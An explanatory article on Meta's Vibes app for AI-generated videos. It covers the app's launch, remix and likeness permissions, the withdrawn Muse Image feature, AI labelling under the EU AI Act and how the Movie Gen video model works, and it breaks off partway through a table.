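# Meta's standalone Vibes app for AI-generated videos

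## What is Vibes, and what did Meta announce in February 2026?

Vibes is Meta's feed of short AI-generated videos. Meta launched it in September 2025 inside its AI assistant app, Meta AI. In February 2026, the company confirmed that it was testing a separate Vibes app just for the videos.

### A feed without filmed clips

A short-video feed shows full-screen clips one at a time, and the viewer swipes up to start the next. Software picks each clip based on what the viewer has finished, skipped, liked or shared before, so viewers don't have to search or follow anyone. TikTok made the format popular, and Instagram has its own version, called Reels. Both depend mostly on videos that people film and upload.

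Vibes is a feed of AI-generated videos that users swipe through. On launch day, BGR's *Meta Launches Vibes, An Instagram-Like Feed For AI Video Slop* compared it with Instagram and said the main difference was that users can't upload their own videos. They have to generate them, typically by typing a description of a scene for a video model (an AI model that turns text or images into video). According to Meta's help pages, users can start with an uploaded photo but must animate a still image before posting it. Meta calls each finished video "a vibe".

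It is also easier to go from watching a video to making one on Vibes than on TikTok. Making another filmed clip of a surfer would take a camera, a surfer and a wave. On Vibes, viewers can tap to open the tools that produced a clip and remix it, changing its visuals, music or style to make a new video.

Vibes is distinctive because it contains only AI-generated videos. People can cross-post what they make there to Instagram and Facebook, where it appears alongside filmed videos, so someone who just wants to see some AI videos could find plenty on Reels.

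### The feed that Vibes replaced

Meta released the Meta AI app in April 2025, about five months before Vibes arrived. It was a separate app for Meta's assistant, which was also available inside Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Vox wrote that the new app looked and worked a lot like ChatGPT, in a passage that the privacy group EPIC republished as *Vox: Mark Zuckerberg's surreal new AI app is the future* (2025). The app ran on Meta's Llama language models and could draw on a user's Facebook or Instagram profile to personalise its answers.

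The Meta AI app also launched with a social feed called Discover, which showed images and conversations that other people had produced with the assistant. Many of those people seemed not to know that they had made their chats public, according to *Meta made its own AI-generated clickbait news feed*. Business Insider journalist Katie Notopoulos called Discover the "saddest place on the internet", and 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* repeated the description with approval. When Vibes came out, Engadget's *Meta now has a feed for AI slop* still introduced the Meta AI app as the one where people had accidentally shared private conversations.

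Meta launched Vibes on 25 September 2025, according to Know Your Meme. The new feed replaced Discover, as Gánem (2025) reported in *Meta Launches Short-Form AI-Generated Video Feed*. Meta didn't mention Discover in its own announcement, *Introducing Vibes*. It described the feed as an "early preview", available in the next version of the app and on the meta.ai website, and promised that it would become more personalised over time. Whatever Meta's reasons for the swap, videos people make to share are much less likely to embarrass them than chats they thought were private.

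In a post that Engadget quoted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Vibes "an early look at some of the new product directions we're exploring". BGR wrote that Vibes was not a standalone app at the time but might become one if it took off.

The European launch followed in November 2025. Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* announced a new version of the Meta AI app across the continent. The selling point was that people could chat with the assistant, manage their AI glasses (Meta's camera-equipped eyewear, which connects to the app) and watch or make videos "in one place". In February 2026, Meta made nearly the opposite case for a standalone Vibes app.

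### What Meta told reporters

The technology site TechCrunch broke the news of a separate app on Thursday, 5 February 2026, and PYMNTS's *Meta Challenges Sora With Standalone Vibes App* summarised the report the same week. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, also carried a statement from Meta, which Social Media Today reproduced. The two quoted statements share two nearly identical sentences, so Meta probably sent both newsrooms the same text and each used a different part.

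In a statement to Platformer, Meta cited "strong early traction" for Vibes in the Meta AI app and said it was testing a standalone app to build on that momentum. Platformer and TechCrunch both reported Meta's explanation that users were increasingly making, finding and sharing AI videos with friends, and that a separate app would give them a more focused and immersive place to do it. In TechCrunch's version, Meta ended by saying it would look to expand the app "based on what we learn from the community".

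Social Media Today reported that Meta was testing the initial version in Brazil and Mexico, a detail that appears in neither quoted passage.

Reports differ on who made the remark about early traction. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) credited it to "a source" who had confirmed it to TechCrunch, which suggests a leak. eWeek's wording is most likely just imprecise, since PYMNTS attributed TechCrunch's information to Meta itself and the same phrase appears in Meta's statement to Platformer. The two outlets also differ on what had been growing. PYMNTS reported growth in the use of Vibes within Meta AI, while eWeek reported growth in the use of Meta AI since Vibes launched. eWeek's version is a much weaker reason to build a video app, since it could be true simply because more people were chatting with the assistant.

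### How much traction?

Meta gave no user numbers with its claim, as eWeek noted at the time. The company had released some other figures in the previous months, but they are largely inconclusive.

According to PYMNTS, Meta said on an October 2025 earnings call that retention for Vibes looked good and that use of the creation tools was growing from week to week. Meta also said that people had made more than 20 billion images with its tools. That total covers Meta's AI tools in general, so it is almost no help in judging Vibes, a video feed that was then about a month old.

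A more relevant claim, which Meta repeated in the European announcement, is that the amount of media people generated in the Meta AI app had risen more than tenfold since Vibes launched. Without a starting figure, the size of that increase is unclear, and the starting figure may have been low because people mainly used the app to chat before Vibes. The claim also measures how much media people made rather than how many people watched it, so someone who generated thirty clips in one evening and never opened the app again would still add thirty to the total.

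About a week before the news of the test, Meta reported that content generation through the Meta AI app had tripled year over year in the last quarter of 2025. Social Media Today found this a little misleading, because people had no simple way to make AI videos in the app until Vibes appeared in late September. The comparison is also odd because the app launched in April 2025 and so didn't exist in the last quarter of 2024. Presumably either the earlier figure came from Meta's other AI tools or Social Media Today described the measure imprecisely.

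The traction may have been real, since companies don't usually build a second app around a feature that everyone ignores. But Meta hadn't disclosed enough for outsiders to tell whether Vibes had fifty thousand regular viewers or five million.

### Testing, building or launching

Press accounts disagreed about how far along the app was. PYMNTS first wrote that Meta was "considering" a standalone app, then that the company was testing one. eWeek used "Tests" in its headline but wrote in the article that Meta was spinning Vibes out. Yang (2026) made the strongest claim in the headline, *Meta confirms it will launch a standalone app, "Vibes"*, but began the article with reports that Meta was developing such an app.

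These words describe different commitments. While a company is building an app, the public can't use it. A test opens the app to some people, often in a few chosen countries, and the company can still change or withdraw it. A launch is a general release, and users can reasonably expect the app to remain available for a while.

Meta announced a test of the app. If people in Brazil and Mexico could already use a first version, then descriptions of Meta as "considering" or "developing" the app were out of date the day they appeared. "Will launch" was too strong, because Meta had said only that it would look to expand the app depending on what it learned, and the quoted statements contain no date for a wider release.

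Meta had announced twelve new apps in 2026 by 1 December, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026*. The twelfth was IRL, a guide to local events that Hutchinson described as "yet another experimental app". At about one new app a month, Meta is unlikely to expect them all to last. So in February, a test in two countries was weak evidence that the company had settled on Vibes as a permanent product, although Meta's help pages still described the app in late November.

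### Why a separate app?

Meta's stated reason for the standalone app was focus, and the Meta AI app did have many other functions. The European announcement lists text conversations with the assistant, image generation, photo editing, importing pictures and footage from the AI glasses, and controls for the glasses. eWeek described the Vibes feed as squeezed between conversation threads and chatbot prompts, while Social Media Today thought that most of the rest of the app concerned pairing the glasses. People who only wanted to watch videos had to go through all this. The Vibes app shows the feed on the whole screen, as TikTok does.

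Meta kept the Vibes feed in the Meta AI app when it launched the separate Vibes app. According to Meta's help pages, a post appears in the feeds of both apps, and people on either can remix it. By mid-2026, the Meta AI app had also gained a "For You" section of news-style stories with AI-generated text and pictures.

Reporters gave competition as another reason. They called the app a rival to Sora because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released Sora five days after Vibes as a dedicated app for making, remixing and browsing AI videos. OpenAI later closed Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Meta's quoted statements don't mention Sora. The comparison reached most readers through TechCrunch, which reported that Meta was positioning its app as a direct competitor.

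Vibes and Sora were compared from their first weeks. *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, an October 2025 essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, opens with the App Store charts, where Sora was ahead, and an admission of error from its author, who had liked Vibes and been unenthusiastic about Sora. The author had expected Sora's clips to be randomly generated material, but the essay explains that they were often funny or featured "cameos" by people the viewer knew.

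That may well be right, but the app store charts were also an awkward way to compare the two, because Vibes wasn't a separate app. Someone might download the Meta AI app to watch AI videos or to set up a new pair of glasses, and people who already had the app could start watching Vibes without adding to the download count. Meta could see who opened the feed, but it couldn't easily learn from that whether people would go out of their way to install an app that offered only AI videos. Testing a separate app in two countries is a fairly direct way to find out, though Meta did not give this as a reason for the test.

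## How do people make, remix and share videos on Vibes?

Most vibes start as a still image. The user describes a scene, Meta AI generates some pictures of it, and the user chooses one to turn into a video. Meta has added many tools since September 2025 and revises its instructions often. In mid-November 2026, it gave nearly the same steps for the Meta AI app, the Vibes app and the meta.ai website.

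### From a prompt to a video

In the Vibes app, the user taps Create and types a prompt. Including the word "me" puts the user in the picture, and an @ followed by a username adds someone else, if that person's settings allow it. Meta AI returns several images. The user taps one, taps Animate, and either describes the movement in a second prompt or leaves the box empty for a default animation. The video can take a few minutes, and the app sends a notification when it's ready. Nothing goes on the feed until the user taps Post.

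People see a picture first, so they can reject a bad composition before they wait for a video. They have less control over the movement. TechRadar's *I've been using the new Meta AI Vibes app* describes a test with the prompt "a girl in Paris", which produced four versions of a woman sitting on a wall, looking at the Eiffel Tower. The reviewer then asked for a seagull to land on her and knock her off. The seagull landed, but the woman's hair flew away in the other direction and her legs stayed behind when she fell.

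Meta advises users to write detailed prompts, but a few extra words may not be enough. Meta says that changing "a polar bear at a pool" to a bear "hanging out" at a pool makes very little difference to the image. Putting the bear in a deck chair changes the image more, because the model then has a specific pose and object to draw.

People can also start with a photo. According to Meta's instructions of 23 November 2026, they can take one in the Vibes app or choose one from their phone, then describe how they want to change or animate it.

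By that month they could also upload filmed video, which BGR had said was impossible on launch day. Meta limits these clips to ten seconds and regenerates them with a new outfit, location or visual style. Users can't post the clips to the feed unaltered. Meta recommends footage without much fast movement, such as someone relaxing in a park rather than playing sports.

### Music, lip sync and voiceover

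At launch, music was the only sound option in the remix menu, according to Android Central's *Meta AI app has a new 'Vibes' feed*. By August 2026, Meta's remix instructions for the Meta AI app also listed lip sync and voiceover. People can also add all three to videos they make from scratch.

To add music, the user searches for a song and chooses which part of it to play. Lip sync makes a face in the picture appear to sing a song or speak typed words. For speech, the user writes a short script and chooses a voice to read it. If the script exceeds the time limit, the user must shorten it before posting.

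Like lip sync, a voiceover uses a typed script and a chosen voice, but nobody in the picture mouths the words. It would suit a video without faces, such as one of an empty beach. A voiceover needs a video, while lip sync also works on still images. Lip sync doesn't require a human face either. The July 2026 store description, shown on the app-tracking site AppGoblin's *Vibes* page, suggests making pets sing and giving characters their own dialogue.

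### Remixing one part at a time

Users can change the people, sound, image or movement when they remix a video. At launch, the menu had no option for changing the people. *OpenAI and Meta launch social video apps* reported that autumn that users couldn't put themselves in Vibes videos.

The options in late November 2026, according to Meta, depended on where the user was working:

| Part of the video | Meta AI app | Vibes app | meta.ai website |
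| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Add or swap one person | Add or swap one person | Not available |
| Sound | Music, lip sync or voiceover | Music | Music |
| Image | New image prompt | New image prompt | New image prompt |
| Movement | New animation prompt | New animation prompt | New animation prompt |

The table may understate what the Vibes app can do with sound. The app's July store description says remixers can change the dialogue and extend the lip sync, and Meta's separate lip-sync instructions say both apps support lip sync in remixes, so the list of remix steps for the Vibes app is probably incomplete.

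People can remix a vibe unless it features a creator whose settings allow nobody else to use their likeness. They can still remix videos that have no prompt or music, though some options may be missing.

Meta notifies the original author only if the remixer shares the result, so people can remix a stranger's video privately without the stranger finding out. Public profiles show how many remixes a person has inspired, according to Meta. That gives people some reason to post videos that others will want to remix.

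Meta also lets users remix a video by applying its editing choices to a clip of their own, without reusing the original footage.

### Following one video through a remix

Suppose Ana types "a clay tortoise in a postman's cap on a harbour wall" into the Vibes app. She gets several images and picks one with a red lighthouse in the background. She then taps Animate and asks for the tortoise to drop a letter into a postbox. The video adds this movement but takes its character and setting from the image she chose. She adds an accordion tune and posts the result.

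Ben, a stranger, sees the video in the Meta AI app and taps Remix. He opens the audio menu, selects lip sync and types "Second class, sorry for the wait." The tortoise now speaks in a voice Ben has picked. The lip sync replaces Ana's tune, but the remix keeps her harbour, cap and letter.

Ben then changes the image by asking for a snowstorm. Meta AI generates new pictures, and he chooses one. He hasn't changed the animation prompt, so the tortoise should still post its letter, although the movement may not be exactly the same. If he replaced that prompt too, he would keep little of Ana's work beyond the idea of a tortoise delivering the post.

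When Ben posts his remix, Ana gets a notification. Her original stays on the feed, and other people can remix either version.

It's less clear whether Ben can read what Ana typed. In September 2025, Vibes displayed prompts in video descriptions, according to Neowin's *Meta launches Vibes video feed for AI generated content because why not*. Meta's 2026 page on profiles says that prompts are visible only to the user. But Meta's remix instructions say that "some vibes won't include a prompt", which implies that others do. Remixers on the website can also edit the image prompt in a separate section. Perhaps Meta keeps conversations with the assistant private but attaches some prompts to posted videos.

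### One profile for both apps

Ana and Ben can find each other because the two apps share profiles and posts. A person needs a Meta account to log in to either app and can create one with Facebook, Instagram, an email address or a phone number. Meta requires a username, but first and last names are optional.

The same profile then works in the Meta AI and Vibes apps and on meta.ai and vibes.ai. According to Meta's *How your profile and content are shared*, followers, comments, likes, blocked accounts and drafts carry over. Drafts stay private until the user posts them. Ana could generate her tortoise in one app and animate it in the other.

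Posts are public and appear in both feeds, on the user's profile and in search results. Meta doesn't mention a friends-only setting in its posting instructions, which is a little surprising because it justified the standalone app partly by saying that people were sharing AI videos with friends. To reach a smaller audience, users can send a video directly instead of posting it.

Users can cross-post vibes to Stories and Reels on Instagram and Facebook. Meta said in its September 2025 announcement that anyone who saw a Meta AI video on Instagram could tap through and remix it in the Meta AI app, so cross-posting also promotes the tools used to make the video.

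Some accounts on the feed are "AI profiles" that don't belong to people. In early December 2026, Meta said these profiles could post to both feeds and that users could follow them like any other account.

### Removing a post and deleting the media

If a user chooses "Remove from feed", the video disappears from both feeds and from their public profile, but it stays in their private media section and they can post it again later. A separate command, "Delete all chats and media", clears their prompts, conversations and generated files but leaves their public vibes up.

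Someone who wants to erase everything might reasonably choose the command with "delete all" in its name, but their posts would stay on the feed unless they also used "Remove all public vibes".

Meta doesn't explain in these instructions what happens to other people's remixes when the original is removed. Its promise that people will no longer find a removed vibe covers only the Meta AI and Vibes apps and websites. If Ana had also posted the tortoise video on Instagram, she would probably have to remove that copy separately.

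### What the separate app adds

Compared with the Meta AI app, the Vibes app mostly adds a simpler layout. Every creation tool in Meta's 2026 instructions for the Vibes app also appears in the instructions for the Meta AI app.

In September 2025, Meta described Vibes as "at the center of the Meta AI app", but by August 2026, people had to open a menu in that app to find it. In the Vibes app, the feed is on the Home tab. People using the Meta AI app type their prompts into the same box they use to chat with the assistant. Meta recommends starting these prompts with "imagine" or "create an image", presumably so that the assistant doesn't treat them as questions. The Vibes app has a separate Create box, and Meta doesn't give that advice for it.

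The Vibes app lacks the Meta AI assistant's other features. Meta says people can ask the assistant questions, generate documents and hold voice conversations in the Meta AI app and on the website. It says the assistant also works on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, but doesn't mention the Vibes app.

People who want more control over the picture have to use meta.ai, where they can set the image's shape and adjust its look with sliders. Meta was also working on a more advanced web editor. In March 2026, TestingCatalog's *Early look* reported that a web version of Vibes already had working projects and a timeline where users could refine clips instead of prompting once and exporting the result. Two months later, Meta's *Bring your ideas to life with Vibes* still listed advanced desktop tools as "coming soon".

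### How Meta personalises the feed

In November 2025, Meta told Europeans that the feed would adapt to their interests, but neither that announcement nor the one at launch explained how Meta would work out what those interests were. Neowin found that users could rate each video "Good" or "Bad" at launch.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its generative AI features to personalise content and ads across its platforms (Meta, 2025). The privacy policy that followed covers prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). So if Ana keeps making tortoise videos, she may start to see tortoises on Instagram, or ads for tortoise food. This depends on the user's region, according to Meta's help pages.

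It's harder to tell whether her Instagram activity affects what she sees on Vibes. Meta says it uses age, gender and interests from across its products to personalise "your interactions with AI". That clearly covers conversations with the assistant, but it might not cover which videos appear in a feed.

Meta publishes "system cards" that explain how individual recommendation systems work in its older products. *Our approach to explaining ranking* describes the general method, in which software predicts which posts a person will engage with from the features of each post, other people's reactions to it and the person's own past behaviour. In April 2026, Meta's list had cards for Facebook, Instagram, Threads and the virtual-reality platform Horizon, but none for Vibes. The page was dated December 2023, long before Vibes existed, so Meta may have neglected to update it rather than chosen to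 keep the information secret.

Vibes probably ranks videos in much the same way. But without a card, users can't tell whether remixing a video counts for more than watching it to the end, or whether the ranking treats posts from AI profiles the same as posts from people.

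## What rules govern faces, voices and AI labels on Vibes?

Before other users can add someone to a video by username, that person has to register a likeness (stored photos and an optional voice recording) and choose who may use it. These permissions are fairly strict, but they apply only to registered likenesses, and Meta doesn't explain in its help pages what protects everyone else.

### Registering a face and a voice

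In the Vibes app, users open their profile settings, tap "Your likeness" and take a photo of themselves with the app. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, they can also upload three more photos, which improve the results, and record their voice for use in videos, but both steps are optional. The Meta AI app has the same menu, and the permissions apply in both apps.

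Meta probably requires a photo taken on the spot to make it harder to register someone else's face, though it doesn't give a reason. The user then picks one of four settings:

| Setting | Who else can make images and videos of the user |
| --- | --- |
| Only me | Nobody |
| Followers I approve | Mutual followers the user has selected |
| Followers I follow back | All mutual followers |
| Everyone | Anyone on the Meta AI or Vibes app |

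Some people don't see all four options, depending on their age or country. Meta doesn't say in its instructions whether the app preselects one, which matters because many people will keep the default.

Someone who chooses "Followers I follow back" can't approve each video in advance. Any mutual follower can make a video of them on a horse or in a prison cell, as long as it complies with Meta's general content rules.

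Meta also seems to offer no separate permission for the voice. People who want friends to use their face but not their voice can skip recording it. Those who have already recorded their voice can rerecord it from the menu, but the only delete option Meta describes removes the whole likeness.

Users can also ask other people for permission, including their Instagram friends. Meta invites those who have neither app to download one and prompts anyone without a likeness to create one, so these requests also help Meta recruit users.

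### What happens when Ana blocks Ben

Suppose Ana, who made the clay tortoise, registers her likeness and chooses "Followers I follow back". She and Ben now follow each other, so he can use her username in a prompt, without asking her first, to make a video of her conducting an orchestra of seagulls.

Ana gets a notification when Ben posts the video. It's less clear whether she gets one while it's still a draft, because Meta promises in one passage to notify people when someone uses their likeness, but in another mentions only created and posted videos. Either way, she can check a menu called "Media that includes me", which shows both posted videos and drafts, even though drafts are otherwise private.

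Ana can delete anything on that list. Meta notifies Ben if she deletes a posted video but not if she deletes a draft, so he may find a draft missing.

Ana then blocks Ben. He can no longer make new images or videos of her, but the seagull video stays up until she deletes it. Unfollowing him would have had the same effect. To get rid of everything, she has to block him and also go through the list.

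If she deleted her likeness, Meta would delete the photo and voice recording she made when she registered, but existing videos of her would remain visible. She could still delete those videos from the same list. Meta doesn't say whether it would also delete the three optional photos.

Ana has less control over copies. As with her own posts, deleting the video in the Meta AI and Vibes apps might not remove a copy that Ben had cross-posted. Her setting also doesn't seem to block remixes, so a stranger who couldn't add her to a new video may still be able to remix Ben's. Meta doesn't explain in its likeness instructions whether the remix would then appear on Ana's list.

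### People who never registered

The permissions apply when someone adds a person with the app's "add" feature or by typing their username. But users can also animate an uploaded photo, and Meta's instructions for this don't mention getting permission from the people in it or checking who they are.

Ben, now blocked, could instead upload a screenshot of one of Ana's holiday photos. Meta's help pages don't describe anything that compares uploaded photos with registered likenesses. Meta may still have a filter that would stop him, as companies often keep the details secret so that people can't work around them.

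If the upload worked, Ana might never find out, because Meta's more detailed description of its notifications covers only the "add" feature. Someone who had never installed either app would be worse off, because they would have no account for Meta to notify and no list to check.

If people share generated content that violates Meta's standards, Meta may remove it and restrict or disable their accounts. Meta also tells users they can generate images of "certain public figures", but doesn't name them or explain whether those figures had to agree.

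The Meta AI terms of service also required users to agree not to upload images that they knew showed residents of Illinois or Texas, unless they were the person's "legally authorized representative" and consented for them. The radio station 92.9 NIN quoted this clause in an article about the update. Both states have laws on biometric data, which is probably why Meta singled them out. Read literally, the clause is very strict, because a friend's casual permission doesn't make the user their legal representative. But it relies on users to read and obey the terms, and it doesn't protect people who live elsewhere.

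### The Instagram feature that Meta withdrew

Meta briefly took the opposite approach to permission when it released Muse Image, an image-generation model, on 7 July 2026. People using Meta AI could put someone in a picture by mentioning that person's public Instagram account in a prompt. The feature covered any adult's public account, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

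The setting that allowed this was on by default for public accounts, so owners didn't have to agree to it, and Meta didn't alert them when someone used their photos, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. It mentions a colleague who didn't know someone was using her face until she was told. On launch day, *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people could opt out in the settings. To do so, they first had to hear about the feature.

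Opting out also left existing images in place, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). This evidence is weaker because the entry is an AI-generated summary. It also lists Muse Video among the models using the photos, although Meta had said it was still developing that model.

Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that privacy advocates, celebrities' representatives and a Hollywood union objected to the feature. On 10 July, Meta added a note to its original announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. PPC Land pointed out that Meta didn't disclose how many images people had made with the feature or how many accounts they had drawn on.

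Meta withdrew only Muse Image's option to mention public accounts. The model stayed in Meta AI and continued to power effects for Instagram Stories, so the Identity Theft Resource Center overstated the change when it wrote that Meta had pulled Muse Image from Instagram entirely.

The withdrawn feature and the Vibes permissions both let users add a person by typing @ and a username, but they differed in almost everything else:

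| | Likeness on Vibes | Public Instagram accounts, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could appear | People who had registered | Any adult with a public account |
| If the person did nothing | Nobody could add them by username | Anyone with access to the feature could add them |
| Notification | Yes, at least for posted videos | No |
| Removing existing media | The person can delete it in the apps | Opting out reportedly left it in place |

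Meta said it had intended to give people control over whether others could use their public content. An opt-out gives some control to people who know about it, but most people never look through their settings and so keep the default. The default likeness setting on Vibes keeps people out of other users' username prompts, whereas the Instagram default in July let strangers use people's public content.

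Even with the feature withdrawn, a stranger can still save a photo from a public Instagram account and upload it to Vibes by hand. Meta's published instructions don't rule this out, though it takes more effort than typing a username, which probably deters some people.

### Labels, watermarks and metadata

Every video on the Vibes feed is AI-generated, so an AI label is more useful when someone shares a video on Instagram or another network, where the video may appear between filmed clips.

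A video can be marked as AI-generated with a visible label, an invisible watermark or metadata. A visible label can be text that an app displays beside the video, such as Meta's "AI info", or a mark on the picture itself. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture that people can't see but software can detect. Metadata is information stored in the video file, such as which tool made the video. Two common metadata standards are IPTC, from the news industry, and C2PA, which a coalition of technology and media companies developed to record where a file came from. Meta uses all of these methods, according to the paper *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale*.

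Meta is less specific about which labels it applies to videos from Vibes. According to its page on identifying AI content, posts, stories and reels made with its AI tools "may be automatically labeled" on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and some have a visible watermark. Schwartz reported in *Meta launches Vibes, a new way of creating and remixing AI videos* that when Vibes launched, its videos appeared in Reels and Stories with tags that traced them back to Meta AI. Yet in its instructions for making videos, Meta promises only to keep labelling AI-generated "images".

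Vibes videos probably carry an invisible watermark. Meta (2025) wrote on its engineering blog that it uses such watermarks to detect AI-generated videos and identify the tools that made them. It had also developed a way to add them on ordinary processors (CPUs), with performance comparable to that of the specialised chips (GPUs) often used for AI. That would help a service that produces many clips. However, Meta's instructions for creating vibes don't mention watermarks or metadata.

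Suppose Ben shares the seagull video as a reel, and a viewer saves it and uploads it to another network. Any "AI info" text won't carry over, since Instagram displays it next to the video. The metadata may also be lost, because social networks routinely re-encode uploads. Meta acknowledged, in a passage that Social Media Today quoted, that editing or re-encoding a video can remove its metadata. A visible watermark would survive unless the viewer cropped or covered it.

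An invisible watermark is more likely to survive because it's part of the picture, and Meta gives this as a reason for preferring it. But the watermark helps viewers only if the other network has software that can read it and chooses to display a label. In July 2026, Meta's head of public policy for Europe mentioned a research demo of a tool that helps people check whether Meta AI made an image, but didn't mention an equivalent for video (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Someone who came across Ben's video on another network might therefore have no practical way to find out where it came from.

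Besides detecting AI content automatically, Meta may require people on Facebook, Instagram and Threads to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they've made with AI, and it may penalise those who don't. Its examples include a lifelike video of people walking around an outdoor market and a reel with a realistic AI voiceover. A cartoon landscape doesn't need a label. Under these rules, Ana's silent clay tortoise would probably be exempt, but Ben's talking version might need a label if the voice sounded real.

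### The EU's transparency rules

Until recently, Meta could largely decide how to mark these videos. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act now requires some marking. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, gave companies four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking the output of AI systems that were already on the market before 2 August. The other duties in Article 50 kept their August start date.

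Providers must mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text so that software can detect them. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Vibes was available in Europe well before August, so Meta presumably qualified for the extra time, which has now run out. People don't have to label content generated before 2 August.

Meta has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content, which companies can use to show that they comply. The code generally asks providers for several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Using several layers makes sense because metadata is easily lost, and a watermark may survive without it. In announcing Meta's decision to sign, Reinisch warned that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people.

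Article 50 separately requires "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, to disclose deepfakes clearly by the time someone first sees them. If Ben makes videos for fun, he has no such duty, because the AI Act excludes personal use, including personal posts of deepfakes on social media. If he regularly made money from his videos, he would count as a deployer and would have to add a label that people can see or hear, rather than rely on Meta's hidden marks.

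The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission lets deployers consider what the audience expects. A realistic video of a politician resigning might therefore not count as a deepfake on Vibes, where viewers should know that everything is AI-generated, but could count as one on Facebook. Creators of obvious satire or fiction can disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

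European law requires Meta to put a mark in Ben's video, but Article 50 doesn't require another network that carries the video to show the mark. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines don't treat companies as deployers if they only pass on other people's AI content and have no authority over the system that made it. The guidelines do encourage these companies to preserve any marks and labels.

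Since 2 December 2026, the July law has also banned AI systems in the EU that generate realistic intimate images or videos of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban can apply to a general tool like Vibes if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such content and the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. This gives Meta a strong legal reason to screen uploads and prompts in Europe. The ban doesn't cover non-intimate videos, such as a fake clip of someone dancing fully clothed.

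Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office can take over in some cases, including when a company builds its app on its own general-purpose AI model. Who supervises Vibes may therefore depend on whose models generate the videos.

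## Which AI models make the videos, and how?

Meta hasn't published a full list of the models behind Vibes. It launched the feed with help from two outside companies, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, and has since released its own image model and previewed a video model. But most current video models work in broadly similar ways, and Meta explained one of its own in detail in 2024.

*Movie Gen* (2024), the Movie Gen team's paper on a family of Meta research models for video, images and sound, contains that explanation. There's no good evidence that Vibes runs on Movie Gen, but the paper's exact figures help show what probably happens after someone taps Animate.

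### Compressing the video

A computer represents a video as a long list of numbers, with three for each pixel in every frame: red, green and blue. A 16-second clip at 16 frames per second has 256 frames, and at 768 by 768 pixels it contains about 453 million numbers. Generating all of them directly would take an enormous amount of computing.

The Movie Gen team therefore trained a separate network, called an autoencoder, to compress videos and rebuild them. Its encoder shrinks the height, width and number of frames each by a factor of eight. It stores 16 numbers at each remaining position instead of three, so it reduces the 256-frame clip to about 4.7 million numbers, 96 times fewer than the original.

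This works because neighbouring pixels and frames are usually similar. If the harbour wall in Ana's tortoise video doesn't change for half a second, there's no need to store it eight times. But compression can introduce flaws. The team found odd spots in some rebuilt videos and traced them to extreme values at a few positions in the compressed version. Penalising such values during training removed the spots.

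The main video model works entirely in this compressed form. During training, the encoder compresses real clips for it. When Ana asks for a new video, there is no clip to compress, so the model starts from random numbers and uses only the autoencoder's other half, the decoder, at the end.

### From noise to a clip

To train the main model, the team took a compressed clip and mixed it with random noise. If t is 0 for pure noise and 1 for the finished video, the mixture is:

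x_t = (1 − t)·noise + t·video

The paper's version includes a correction of 0.00001, which is too small to matter here. Given the mixture, the value of t and a caption, the model has to predict the direction from the noise to the video:

direction = video − noise

Software then measures the squared difference between the predicted and true directions and adjusts the model to reduce the average error. Researchers call this method flow matching.

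For example, one of the 4.7 million numbers might be −0.6 in the noise and 1.0 in the real clip. A quarter of the way from noise to clip, at t = 0.25, the mixture is −0.2. The direction is 1.0 − (−0.6) = 1.6. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, which takes −0.2 to 1.0.

When the model generates a new video, nobody knows the final value in advance. The software starts with pure noise, runs the model to get a direction, moves every number a small step that way, and repeats:

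new x = old x + step size × predicted direction

A single big step would be much faster, but the result would be poor. Pure noise contains no information about the clip, so only the prompt guides the first prediction, and countless videos would fit "a clay tortoise in a postman's cap on a harbour wall". A model that minimises squared error predicts something like the average of those videos, which is blurry. After one small step, the mixture fits some of the videos slightly better than others, so the next prediction can be more specific. Different starting noise leads to a different result, so one prompt can produce several versions of a scene.

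The prompt influences every step. Movie Gen uses three text encoders, which turn words into numbers that each layer of the video model can use. One encoder works character by character and helps with lettering in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign.

The team trained the model on captions that another AI model wrote for roughly a hundred million clips. These captions averaged 100 words, and most were far longer than what people are likely to type on a phone. If the models behind Vibes were trained similarly, that may be part of why Meta recommends detailed prompts.

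After the last step, the decoder turns the compressed numbers back into frames. Decoding a long clip all at once would need too much memory, so the software decodes it in overlapping chunks of 32 frames and blends the overlaps. A smaller model can then enlarge the result to full HD. Another model uses the finished video and an optional text prompt to generate matching sound effects and music.

### Why longer clips need so much more computing

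Movie Gen's main model is a transformer, the same general type of network that chatbots use. A chatbot's transformer processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. In Movie Gen, a token is a two-by-two block of positions in the compressed video. Each token covers 16 by 16 pixels across eight frames.

| Stage | Frames | Height | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original video | 256 | 768 | 768 |
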